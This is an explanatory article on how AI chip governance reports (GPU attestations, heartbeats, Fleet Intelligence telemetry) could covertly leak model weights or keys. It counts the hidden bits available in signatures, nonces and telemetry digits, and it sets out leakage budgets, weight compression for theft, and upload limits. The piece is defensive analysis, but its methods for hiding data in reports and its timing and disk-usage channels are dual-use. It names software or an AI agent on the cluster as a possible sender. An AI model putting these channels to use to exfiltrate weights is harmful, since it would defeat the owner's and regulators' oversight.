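# Covert channels in AI chip governance reports: how attestations, logs and heartbeats could leak secrets, and how to limit it

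## What AI chips would report, and who fears a leak

AI accelerators are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Only a few firms design and make the best ones, and a frontier model needs many of them working together, so governments and researchers see the chips as a practical place to check whether AI developers follow rules. In many proposals, the chip or a device beside it would regularly send an outside party a message, called a governance report, to show that the chip's owner complies. The report may be an attestation (a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware or configuration), a heartbeat (a short message sent on a schedule to show that a device is present and untampered) or telemetry (recurring measurements such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors). The host, which papers on verification often call the "prover", is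 the party that owns or operates the chips. The verifier is the outside party that receives the reports.

The machines that send these reports also hold the host's most valuable secrets, especially a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The host otherwise tries to let very little information out of the building, but governance reports leave regularly and with permission. This raises the questions of whether a message that reads "all OK" could also carry some of the weights or a cryptographic key, how much could get out this way, and what the host could do about it.

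### What the reports are for

Locating exported chips is the use closest to becoming law. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. One way to detect a diverted chip is to have a trusted server ping it, sending a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. Real networks are slower, so the true distance is usually much shorter. The method works only if the server can verify which chip replied.

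A verifier also needs to know which firmware a chip is running. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Attestation is meant to stop a host from replacing the firmware undetected, which would let the host make the chip report anything.

The most ambitious use is to check limits on AI training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report how much computation a training run used, which accelerators took part in it, or where they were. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government had to rely on the developers' own figures. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip could supply the count instead, and states that distrust one another might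 accept that count even if they would never accept each other's promises.

### Bits, keys, hashes and signatures

A bit is a choice between two options, 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, and *n* bits can identify one of 2ⁿ possibilities. Bits also measure hidden information. If a device may send any of four equally acceptable messages, its choice can pass two bits to someone who knows the code, whatever the messages appear to be about.

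A key is a string of bits, often 256 of them, that locks or unlocks data or proves an identity. It is tiny compared with what it protects. A thief who has already copied an encrypted file of weights needs only the key to read it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of a chip's private key could report false information in that chip's name.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. So a verifier can check a large firmware file against a list of approved versions by comparing 32-byte hashes.

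A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device computes the signature from the message and a private key, which should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature fits that exact message, and the check fails if someone has altered the message in transit. O'Gara and colleagues describe small separate components that would store the private key and sign messages. They caution that even a trustworthy component's output is only as reliable as the data it receives.

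A valid signature shows the host who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is free of hidden data. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures, and a dishonest device can encode data by choosing among them. This is a subliminal channel, a covert channel inside a cryptographic value, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons came across through work on monitoring arms treaties. The host can't detect the hidden data by eye, because signatures, hashes and well-encrypted stolen data all look like random bits.

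### Why the host cannot just block the message

Companies want to keep trade secrets from a regulator and from anyone who might later steal the regulator's files. O'Gara and colleagues argue that military users of AI chips would have even more to lose, and that fear of leaks alone could push developers to move faster to stay ahead of whatever their rivals might learn. They also argue that reporting schemes unavoidably add communication channels to machines whose owners would prefer fewer.

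A host that finds a report suspicious can't freely block or trim it, as a security team normally would with an outgoing message. Editing the report breaks the signature, and withholding it may count as a violation. The verifier has good reason to insist that reports arrive unaltered, since the host is the party under suspicion. Most work on chip security protects a chip's user against outsiders, but in governance, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the users themselves may be the attackers. A workable scheme has to keep the host from forging reports and keep everyone else from using them to spy on the host, and a measure that helps with one of these aims can easily hurt the other.

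### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. A customer runs a program, the "service", that belongs to someone else, and has to give it confidential data to work on. The customer needs to be sure that the service does not pass the data to the program's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong answers, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

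Lampson lists ways the service can leak data to its owner. Some are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the owner reads later, but others are harder to spot. The service can open and close a file while the owner's program checks whether it is locked, reading locked as 1 and free as 0. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program on the same machine measures the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but suitable coding will get the data through as long as there is any effect at all.

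The bill is the item on Lampson's list most like a governance report. The owner of the service must receive a copy of the bill, much as the verifier must receive the report, and the service can encode data in it. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more. To eliminate it, he proposed masking, in which the customer, rather than the service, determines everything that goes into the channel. With a published price list, the customer can work out the bill, and the owner of the service can turn down the job if the amount looks wrong.

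Masking does not carry over directly to AI chips, because a verifier who suspects the host has little reason to trust a report that the host fills in. Total isolation, the simplest of Lampson's rules, is also impossible because the chip must send reports. His less demanding alternative suits AI chips better. It accepts some leakage but limits the channel's capacity, the highest rate, in bits per second, at which the channel can reliably carry information.

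The term "covert channel" comes from the same paper. Lampson used it narrowly, for things never intended to transfer information, such as a program's effect on system load, and he classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Later usage is broader and suits governance reports better. In this sense, a covert channel is any way of sending information through something not meant to carry it, such as a spare field in a message or the time the message is sent. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

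A side channel leaks information by accident rather than through a deliberate sender. An observer can infer secrets from the chip's power draw or how long a calculation takes. In open over-collection, the verifier asks for more information than the job requires, and the host can see the request and object to it during negotiations.

The same field can cause all of these problems. Suppose each accelerator reports its power draw every second. The readings openly show when a large training run begins, which may be more than the verifier needs to know. An analyst might also infer something about the model's design from how the readings rise and fall, although no one meant to disclose it. And a malicious program could run the chip hard for one second to signal a 1 and let it idle for the next to signal a 0. Taking fewer readings helps in every case. Adding noise to them works less well against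 the malicious program than against the analyst, because the program can repeat its message until it gets through.

### Who could be sending

Leaking data through a report requires access to a secret and some influence over what an outside accomplice can observe, and several parties could have both.

The company that designs the chip or writes its firmware is in the strongest position to leak secrets through reports. Its code helps to assemble the report and request the signature, and may be able to read the memory where the weights sit. The company needs only a hidden function that survives review, either in the silicon or in a later firmware update. O'Gara and colleagues observe that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for defenders to find Trojans, malicious circuits concealed in the design. The likely recipient of the secrets is the designer itself or an intelligence service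 that has pressured or infiltrated it. If that service's government also runs the verification scheme, it receives the reports directly. A designer would lose a great deal if customers found such a function, so it would probably behave like the "covertly adversarial" attacker in the classification that O'Gara and colleagues adopt, who will spend heavily on an attack but is very keen to avoid detection.

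Added monitoring hardware is appealing because factories keep making more chips without governance features, and a retrofit could bring those chips into a scheme. The hardware's maker controls the device's code, its keys and the exact form of each report, but has less access to secrets because the device can monitor only what it is connected to. A power sensor cannot read model weights, but a device on the network cables might if the host sends them unencrypted. Otherwise, the maker needs something inside the chip to signal the secret through a quantity the device measures. The receiver would most likely be whoever commissioned the hardware, meaning the verifier or a government behind it.

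An intruder who has broken into the host's network may have more trouble getting a secret out than finding it, because many frontier developers are trying to separate their most sensitive systems from outside networks. A governance report is an attractive way out because the host has agreed not to block it. The intruder must control something that affects the report's content or timing. The server that collects and forwards heartbeats may be enough, because delaying a message by a fraction of a second requires no signing key. The verifier does not have to be complicit. An accomplice who watches the network connection can see the delays, and one who steals the verifier's archive can read whatever the messages contain. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitoring agency would become a target for this reason, even if it never misused its access.

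Software running on the chip is the weakest sender and is easy to overlook. It might be a cloud customer's job, a library containing planted malicious code, or an AI agent working on the cluster. It cannot write the report or reach the signing key, but it may well have the weights in memory because it uses them. By varying its workload, it can change the power, temperature and utilisation figures that then leave the site under a valid signature. The service in Lampson's 1973 example did much the same thing by slowing down a shared computer. The receiver must be able to see the telemetry, so it could be an employee of the verifier or of a firm that stores the verifier's data.

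A fix aimed at one sender may not affect another. For example, removing the random number from signatures takes away one way for the firmware author to leak data, but it doesn't stop a program from leaking data through the power meter's readings.

### The distrust is already here

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator was concerned about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its products had such backdoors. In a statement the following month, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that these would give hackers a way in (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Part of the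 statement was aimed at Americans who had suggested building such switches.

A buyer cannot easily check a designer's denial, and even an honest designer cannot show that a chip has no hidden function. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip with a deliberate backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls if they established their authority to do so. Worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chip from wide adoption, and O'Gara and colleagues expect people to judge any plan to monitor AI hardware with Clipper in mind.

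The United States is close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department a year from enactment to impose this requirement and write a reporting rule. Under that rule, companies would have to report any failure to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including signs of tampering. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits would count.

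So the Act would not necessarily make any chip send anything, but the technical assessments favor having chips do so. The CSET researchers whose work Tavenner discusses looked at five categories of location check and judged that only physical inspection and pinging currently meet their standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since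 announced it will require newer cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

Congressional leaders plan to attach the Act, with two other chip bills, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Beijing had denounced that plan by July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan required and that the text of the defence package could appear within days. The Act was not yet law as of early December 2026.

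The fear that weights might leak through such reports is based on what is possible. The Chinese complaint did not concern weights, and O'Gara and colleagues, in their discussion of privacy, write about what reporting "could" expose and what companies "may" worry about. How seriously to take the possibility depends on quantities that can only be worked out for a concrete case.

### An example site

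Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, about the number that O'Gara and colleagues associate with training a frontier system. They mention sites already under construction for several times as many. The host's main secret is a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Each accelerator sends the verifier one signed heartbeat per minute, so the whole site sends 144 million a day.

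If every heartbeat hid one bit, the site would leak 100,000 bits a minute, or roughly 1,700 bits per second. At that rate, leaking the full set of weights would take about 152 years. But a single accelerator could leak a 256-bit key in a little over four hours, and 256 accelerators together could leak one in a minute.

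## Listing everything a report carries

One hidden bit per heartbeat was an assumption that kept the arithmetic simple. To find out how many bits a real report could hide, the host must list every field that leaves the site, who sets its value and how anyone could check it. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia plans to require of newer cloud providers outside the United States, is a useful example because Nvidia publishes the list of fields. Nvidia offers the software free as a maintenance tool, and a host can normally switch it off, but it sends much the same data a verifier would want.

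### What Fleet Intelligence sends

A small program called an agent runs on each machine that contains GPUs, the graphics processors that serve as AI accelerators. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists about 45 items of machine metadata, which the agent collects once, then again when they change. They include each GPU's model and serial number, the driver and firmware versions, the machine's name and network addresses, the time it last started, and the size and used space of its disks. The agent also collects more than 50 recurring metrics. These include familiar ones, such as power, temperature and memory in use, and much more detailed ones, such as the volume of data passing between GPUs and the share of time the circuits for each number format are busy.

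Error counts cover memory faults, corrupted transfers and "XID errors", Nvidia's term for serious driver or hardware faults. Event records add warnings and state changes. The agent also gathers the evidence for a GPU attestation.

According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page, the agent by default exports health data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs an attestation every 24 hours. The host can set the export interval anywhere from one second to a day. The agent retries a failed export up to three times. Each agent covers a whole machine, so if the example site had eight accelerators per machine, 12,500 agents would report every minute.

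The data travels to Nvidia's servers over an encrypted connection, with separate destinations for metrics, logs and the random numbers used in attestation. The attestation evidence goes to another Nvidia service, which compares it with the expected values and, as NVIDIA explains, returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support attestation, while the older Hopper GPUs send only telemetry. This arrangement is uncomfortable for the host because Nvidia designed the chip, wrote the agent, receives the reports and judges the evidence.

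### What an open, read-only agent lets the host check

NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under an open licence and describes the agent as read-only, meaning it does not change the machine's settings. The host can review the code and compile its own copy. It can also run the agent in an offline mode, described on NVIDIA's *Usage* page, which writes the data to local files. The host can then spot any field in those files that is missing from the published list. It can also turn off the detailed activity metrics and keep the rest.

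But "read-only" limits what the agent does to the machine, not what it sends. The published code also covers only the last part of the path a reading takes. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page shows that a reading passes from the GPU through the driver, a software library called NVML and a service called DCGM before it reaches the agent. If something earlier on that path altered the last digits of a power reading, the agent would forward the altered number, and reviewing the agent's code would not reveal the change.

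Those earlier stages are hard to inspect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that Nvidia supplies important GPU firmware only as binary files. The researchers also scanned the control registers of an H100 GPU in its most protected mode and found 1,042 locations that still returned non-zero values. Nvidia publishes no specification of what those registers do.

A local sample is also limited because it shows only what the agent wrote on one occasion. A hidden function could stay inactive until a certain date or until the server sends a certain number. A host that compiles the agent from reviewed code can largely rule out such a function in the agent, but not in the firmware underneath.

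The verifier, by contrast, has to guard against false reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a host in control of the software could invent telemetry or replay old readings. A governance version of Fleet Intelligence would therefore have to collect and sign data where the host can't interfere. The host would then lose some of the checks it has now, including the freedom to compile the agent itself and turn fields off.

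### Inside a GPU attestation

An attestation begins when the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once. The GPU must return a signed message that depends on the nonce. An old message won't match a new nonce, so the host cannot replay a report from before it changed the firmware.

The format comes from SPDM, a standard for checking the identity and firmware of hardware components. A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how Nvidia's driver requests SPDM's "signed measurements" from a security processor inside the GPU. Each measurement is usually a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. An Nvidia GPU returns 64 measurement records and an "opaque" block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

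The reply also contains a nonce that the GPU chooses itself. The *SPDM Specification*, published by the industry group DMTF, explains that a device adds one so that the other party can't dictate exactly what the device signs. The host therefore can't ask to remove the field without weakening the protocol.

To check the signature, the verifier needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU. It learns this from certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain party. Nvidia uses a chain of five, from the company's root certificate down to the one for the key that signs the report. The GPU derives that key from measurements it takes as it starts up. The verifier checks the chain, asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, checks the report's signature, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

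The verifying program can run on the host's own machine. The site can then send out only the result and keep the raw evidence. Intel (2026) gives a sample result for two GPUs. Most of its entries are true-or-false claims and version numbers, but it also contains a 256-bit nonce and a 48-digit identifier for each GPU.

Even then, the program has to query Nvidia about the certificates, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* page shows that these queries contain nonces of their own. A host that lists only "the report" would miss these queries, as well as downloads of reference values, software updates and any other traffic that the scheme requires it to allow.

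### Four classes of field

Once the list is complete, the host can sort the fields by how well it could catch a false value.

A **constant** field is the same in every message, as with the message type or the GPU's memory capacity. Any change gives it away.

A **recomputable** field can change, but the host can work out the correct value itself. Examples are the driver version, the hash of an approved firmware file, and a percentage calculated from two other fields.

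The host can check a **range** field only for plausibility. A GPU under heavy load should draw about 700 watts, but the host cannot prove that the right figure was 703 rather than 698. The host's own power meter would reduce the number of plausible values but still leave more than one, because two instruments rarely agree exactly.

A **free** field could hold almost anything without raising suspicion. Examples include nonces, the last digits of timestamps, newly created identifiers and the text of error messages.

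Some fields change class over time. A serial number that the factory assigned before the host trained its model cannot contain that model's weights, and it never changes afterwards. But an identifier that software generates during installation is typically 128 bits long and could hide part of a key when it first appears. After that it stays constant, so it can't leak anything more.

Measurements also need a closer look, because the host can check a hash only if it has the original file or a trustworthy reference value. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* marks some entries for one of the company's network cards as having no published reference value, including the card's minimum firmware security versions. That entry is only three bytes long, but a full 48-byte hash with no reference value would be a free field of 384 bits. It could be used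 only once if it never changed.

### Counting the free bits

If the host would accept any of *N* values in a field, the field can hide at most log₂ *N* bits per message. A constant field has only one acceptable value, so it can't hide anything. For a range field, *N* depends on how accurately the host can check the number and how precisely the number is reported.

The table applies this to the GPU's reply in an attestation, using the field sizes in the current version of SPDM. Nvidia's chips may follow an earlier version with a slightly different layout. The table also assumes that the GPU signs with ECDSA P-384, the algorithm Nvidia lists for components of its switch systems.

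| Part of the reply | Size | Class | Most it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, message type, lengths | 10 bytes | Constant or recomputable | 0 bits |
| Measurements with reference values | 64 records | Recomputable | 0 bits |
| GPU's nonce | 32 bytes | Free | 256 bits |
| Opaque data | Up to 1,024 bytes | Recomputable where the host can decode it, otherwise free | Up to 8,192 bits |
| Copy of a value from the request | 8 bytes | Recomputable | 0 bits |
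| Signature | 96 bytes | Free among valid signatures | About 384 bits |

The signature can hide fewer than 768 bits because most 96-byte strings would fail the check. The signature and nonce together have 640 free bits. The opaque data could raise the total to more than 8,800 if the host cannot decode any of it.

A GPU's nonce is 256 bits long, so a single attestation could leak a 256-bit key. But leaking the weights at 640 bits per GPU per day would take the example site's 100,000 accelerators about 340 years. Even if the leak filled all of the opaque data, it would take about 25 years.

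Telemetry is the larger channel for leaking weights. The next table covers part of one sample from one GPU. The tolerances are illustrative, and the count assumes the agent sends ratios as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits.

| Field | What the host can confirm | Acceptable values | Most it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model, memory capacity | Exact value | 1 | 0 bits |
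| Temperature, in whole degrees | Within 2 °C | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Power, in whole watts | Within 10 W | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Energy used, in millijoules | Within 1% of a minute's use at 700 W | 840,000 | 19.7 bits |
| Timestamp, in nanoseconds | Within 1 millisecond | 2 million | 20.9 bits |
| Twelve activity ratios, each near 0.7 | Within 0.01 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ each | 568 bits |

The total is about 616 bits. If every accelerator on the example site sent such a sample once a minute and a dishonest component filled all the available space with weight data, the full set of weights would leak in about 90 days.

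That is an upper limit, and reaching it would take a component that can both read the weights and set the last digits of every reading. Firmware might be able to do both, but a program that only runs on the GPU could not, because it can nudge the real power draw but can't choose the fifteenth decimal place of a ratio. Most of the capacity for hidden data comes from digits that no verifier needs. With the same tolerance, twelve ratios reported as whole percentages could hide only 19 bits.

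### Channels that no field list shows

Even a field that the host can recompute exactly may carry a message. Fleet Intelligence reports each disk's used space in bytes, and the sample values in Nvidia's documentation are for a disk with about 5.6 billion bytes free. A malicious program could save a file whose size encodes a number, and the reported disk usage would still be accurate. If the disk allocates space in blocks of 4,096 bytes, the program can choose among about 1.4 million sizes, enough to encode 20 bits.

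So the host also has to ask what could influence each value and what an outsider could observe besides the fields. In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a method for this called the shared resource matrix. Each row is an attribute of the system that more than one party can affect or observe, and each column is a party or operation. An M in a cell means the party or operation can modify the attribute, and an R means it can read it.

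The analyst then adds indirect effects. If a workload can change the GPU's power draw, and the agent copies the power reading into a message, then the workload can change the message. The analyst repeats this step until it adds no new entries. Any row with an M for a possible sender and an R for a possible receiver is a candidate channel.

Here is a small matrix for Fleet Intelligence, with asterisks marking the indirect entries.

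| Shared attribute | Workload | Agent | Verifier | Eavesdropper on the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power draw | M | R | R* | – |
| Disk space used | M | R | R* | – |
| Whether DCGM responds | M | R | R* | – |
| Load on the main processor | M | R | R* | R* |
| Contents of the message | M* | M | R | – |
| Length of the message | M* | M | R | R |
| Time the message leaves | M* | M | R | R |

The host would have found the first two rows from the field list, but probably not the third. If DCGM stops responding, the agent marks the GPU checks that depend on it as degraded, while its other checks continue. A program that could overload DCGM and then let it recover might use that status to send one bit per report.

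The eavesdropper can use the last two rows too. Encryption hides a message's contents but usually not its approximate length, and a message that lists errors is longer than one that doesn't. Ordinary software can cause errors on purpose. Researchers studying Nvidia's confidential computing system wrote a program that triggered GPU memory faults. A program might also keep the main processor busy so that the agent sends its message slightly late.

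In Kemmerer's method, the analyst then checks whether each candidate's sender can force the change, whether the receiver can detect it, and whether the two can coordinate when to send and when to look. A timing channel also requires some form of clock. The analyst can discard many candidates at this stage, often because the two parties are allowed to communicate openly anyway. The matrix does not show how fast the remaining channels are, and it misses any channel whose row the analyst leaves out. For example, an analyst who forgets that the agent retries failed exports will not discover that the number of retries could carry a message.

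### What honest telemetry gives away

True readings can show when a GPU is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how reliable this is by recording nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory in use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, of which 867 were AI training, 352 were inference (using a finished model) and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

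They used these runs to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. On runs not used to build it, it correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest. It worked almost as well with five seconds of data as with thirty.

The researchers then tried to disguise training, for example by slowing the chip's clock or scattering training steps among long stretches of inference. The classifier averaged 92.2% against types of disguise that were new to it. Its lowest score was 43%, against an evader who knew how an earlier version worked and updated only a small set of added weights.

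Rahman and Tajdari call the signals privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or settings. That is accurate, but the signals can still reveal when a company is training, which a competitor would like to know. The disguises are also indirect evidence for covert channels because they show that ordinary software can deliberately reshape telemetry. The study did not try to send data this way, so it does not show how fast such a channel would be.

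Less frequent readings would not necessarily hide the difference between training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two machines every 15 seconds and averaged it over five minutes. Training produced about 1 gigabyte per second and inference about 10 kilobytes per second. Traffic also varied with the type of inference. Image generation peaked near 700 kilobytes per second, while text summarisation stayed well below that. The test used only four GPUs, so the exact figures will not apply to a large site, but a 100,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Synchronising the machines only once every 500 training steps narrowed the gap, cutting total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

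Fleet Intelligence reports some things that Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals don't include. One metric measures the activity of the GPU's integer circuits. NVIDIA recommends it for analysing "quantized" inference, where a company has converted its model to less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run. Someone reading that metric might learn that the host is serving a model and something about how the model was compressed.

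A device attached to the power supply can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the result barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

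They also cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's architecture and even its weights. A host that accepts an external meter should therefore list the sampling rate in its inventory beside the quantity measured, and find out whether the device sends out the raw trace or only a verdict.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. Verifiers would then have reason to ask for more signals, or more frequent ones, which would give the host more to check.

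## Deciding how much leakage is tolerable

If the host removed every digit and field that it couldn't check, the verifier would learn very little from the report. So the host has to set a leakage budget, the most hidden information it will let the reports carry over a stated period. The budget depends mainly on how large a secret is and how long it has to stay secret.

The basic calculation is:

time to leak = size of the secret ÷ (compression factor × rate)

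The size is in bits and the rate is in hidden bits per second. The compression factor is how many times smaller the sender can make the secret before sending it. For a cryptographic key it is 1, because random bits don't compress.

The table applies this to one hidden bit per heartbeat, first for the whole example site (1,667 bits per second) and then for a single accelerator. The sizes of the source file and the training recipe (the settings and data mixture used to produce a model) are illustrative.

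| Secret | Size in bits | Whole site | One accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 TB | 8 × 10¹² | 152 years | 15 million years |
| Weights compressed 16-fold | 5 × 10¹¹ | 9.5 years | 950,000 years |
| Source file, 1 MB | 8 million | 80 minutes | 15 years |
| Training recipe, 10 KB | 80,000 | 48 seconds | 56 days |
| Key | 256 | 0.15 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| One-bit fact | 1 | One heartbeat | One heartbeat |

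The whole-site column assumes that heartbeats are spread evenly over the minute and that each accelerator sends a different piece of the same secret. The second assumption is plausible for weights, since a large model is already spread over many chips, but it holds for a key only if the chips share that key.

The weights are about 31 billion times as large as the key. One bit per heartbeat could leak a shared key in less than a second, though a host that looked only at the first row might reasonably decide that this rate is harmless.

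### How far a thief can shrink the weights

AI companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a compressed model still has to answer quickly. A thief can compress the model further, because the stolen file can be useless until it is repaired, which takes time and computing power. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller this makes the file in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

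They cut each layer's weights into groups and clustered similar groups. A "codebook" holds one representative for each cluster, so the file can store a short codebook number in place of each group. They then calculated the remaining errors and compressed those in the same way, for one to four rounds. To reverse the process, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebooks and trained the damaged model further.

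Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained the rebuilt model on 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The rebuilt model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the rebuilt model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

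Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score also overstates how complete the repair was, because the model's error in predicting ordinary text (lower is better) rose from 3.28 to 3.69. At 0.58 bits per weight, the exam score fell to 48.4%.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, recovered less well. Its exam score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight (about 7-fold compression) and to 48.5% at about 11-fold. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so this test doesn't establish whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more repair.

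The paper also mentions much larger factors, up to 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, but these are extrapolations. For that model, Brown and colleagues measured only how far the compressed weights were from the originals, and did not fully test whether the rebuilt model still worked. Larger models tended to compress better by this measure, which would be bad news for frontier developers if the same held for performance.

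The compression factor also depends on what the host's terabyte contains. Companies often run models at a half or a quarter of their original size. If the example host already stores its weights at 4 bits each, reducing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only 3.5-fold, and leaking it at one bit per heartbeat would take about 44 years. With 160-fold compression, the leak would take about 11 months. The cautious choice is to assume 160-fold compression, because the host can't rule it out and underestimating compression could let the whole model leak.

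With 16-fold compression, the sampled GPU readings would need less than six days to leak the full weights, instead of 90.

The sender has to compress the data inside the site, which takes computation and storage that the host might notice. Brown and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by working on small chunks at a time. They also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made compression only 3–10% harder, so a host should not rely on this defence.

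### The chance of noticing

A slow leak gives the host more time to catch it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability *p* of detection each day. If the leak takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. They set *p* at 0.1% but stress that the right value depends heavily on the circumstances.

With their value, a 9.5-year leak of the key from the example site would have about a 3% chance of finishing undetected. With 160-fold compression, the leak would take 347 days and the chance would rise to about 71%.

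For governance reports, even 0.1% a day may be too optimistic. Bits hidden in a valid random signature look exactly like ordinary random bits, so watching the traffic for longer does not necessarily help the host detect the leak, though it might still find the malicious code or catch the accomplice. It is safer to judge a slow leak against the model's useful life. If the weights will be obsolete in two years, a channel that needs ten years to leak them is tolerable whether or not anyone notices it.

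### Upload limits

The idea of using a model's size to protect it predates these compression results. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed a cap on all data leaving the servers that run a model. Even an attacker who controlled every server would then need a very long time to get the weights out.

The difficulty is that those servers have to send answers to customers. Redwood Research illustrated the scale of this output with a then-hypothetical GPT-6 that had 100 terabytes of weights and wrote a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If each token could be compressed to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

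To get the text that small, the developer would run a weaker model, one it could tolerate losing, both inside and outside the protected site. The weaker model would predict the stronger one's answers, and only corrections to its predictions would cross the boundary. In an experiment with small models, this took less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

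The author estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. The proposal depends on keeping leakage through other channels, such as message timing, negligible.

By May 2025 at least one large developer, Anthropic, was using the idea. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the company's weights. They are among the measures Anthropic designed to protect weights from non-state attackers. According to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company expected eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught. It is unclear how low the limits are now.

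An upload cap is attractive for governance reports because it counts every outgoing bit, so the host doesn't need to know which ones carry hidden data. But if each signed heartbeat were 200 bytes, the example site's heartbeats would total about 2.7 million bits per second. That is enough to send the full weights every 35 days, or a 16-fold compressed copy about every two days. A cap just high enough to let the heartbeats through would therefore be too loose by itself, and the host also has to limit how much of each message can hide data.

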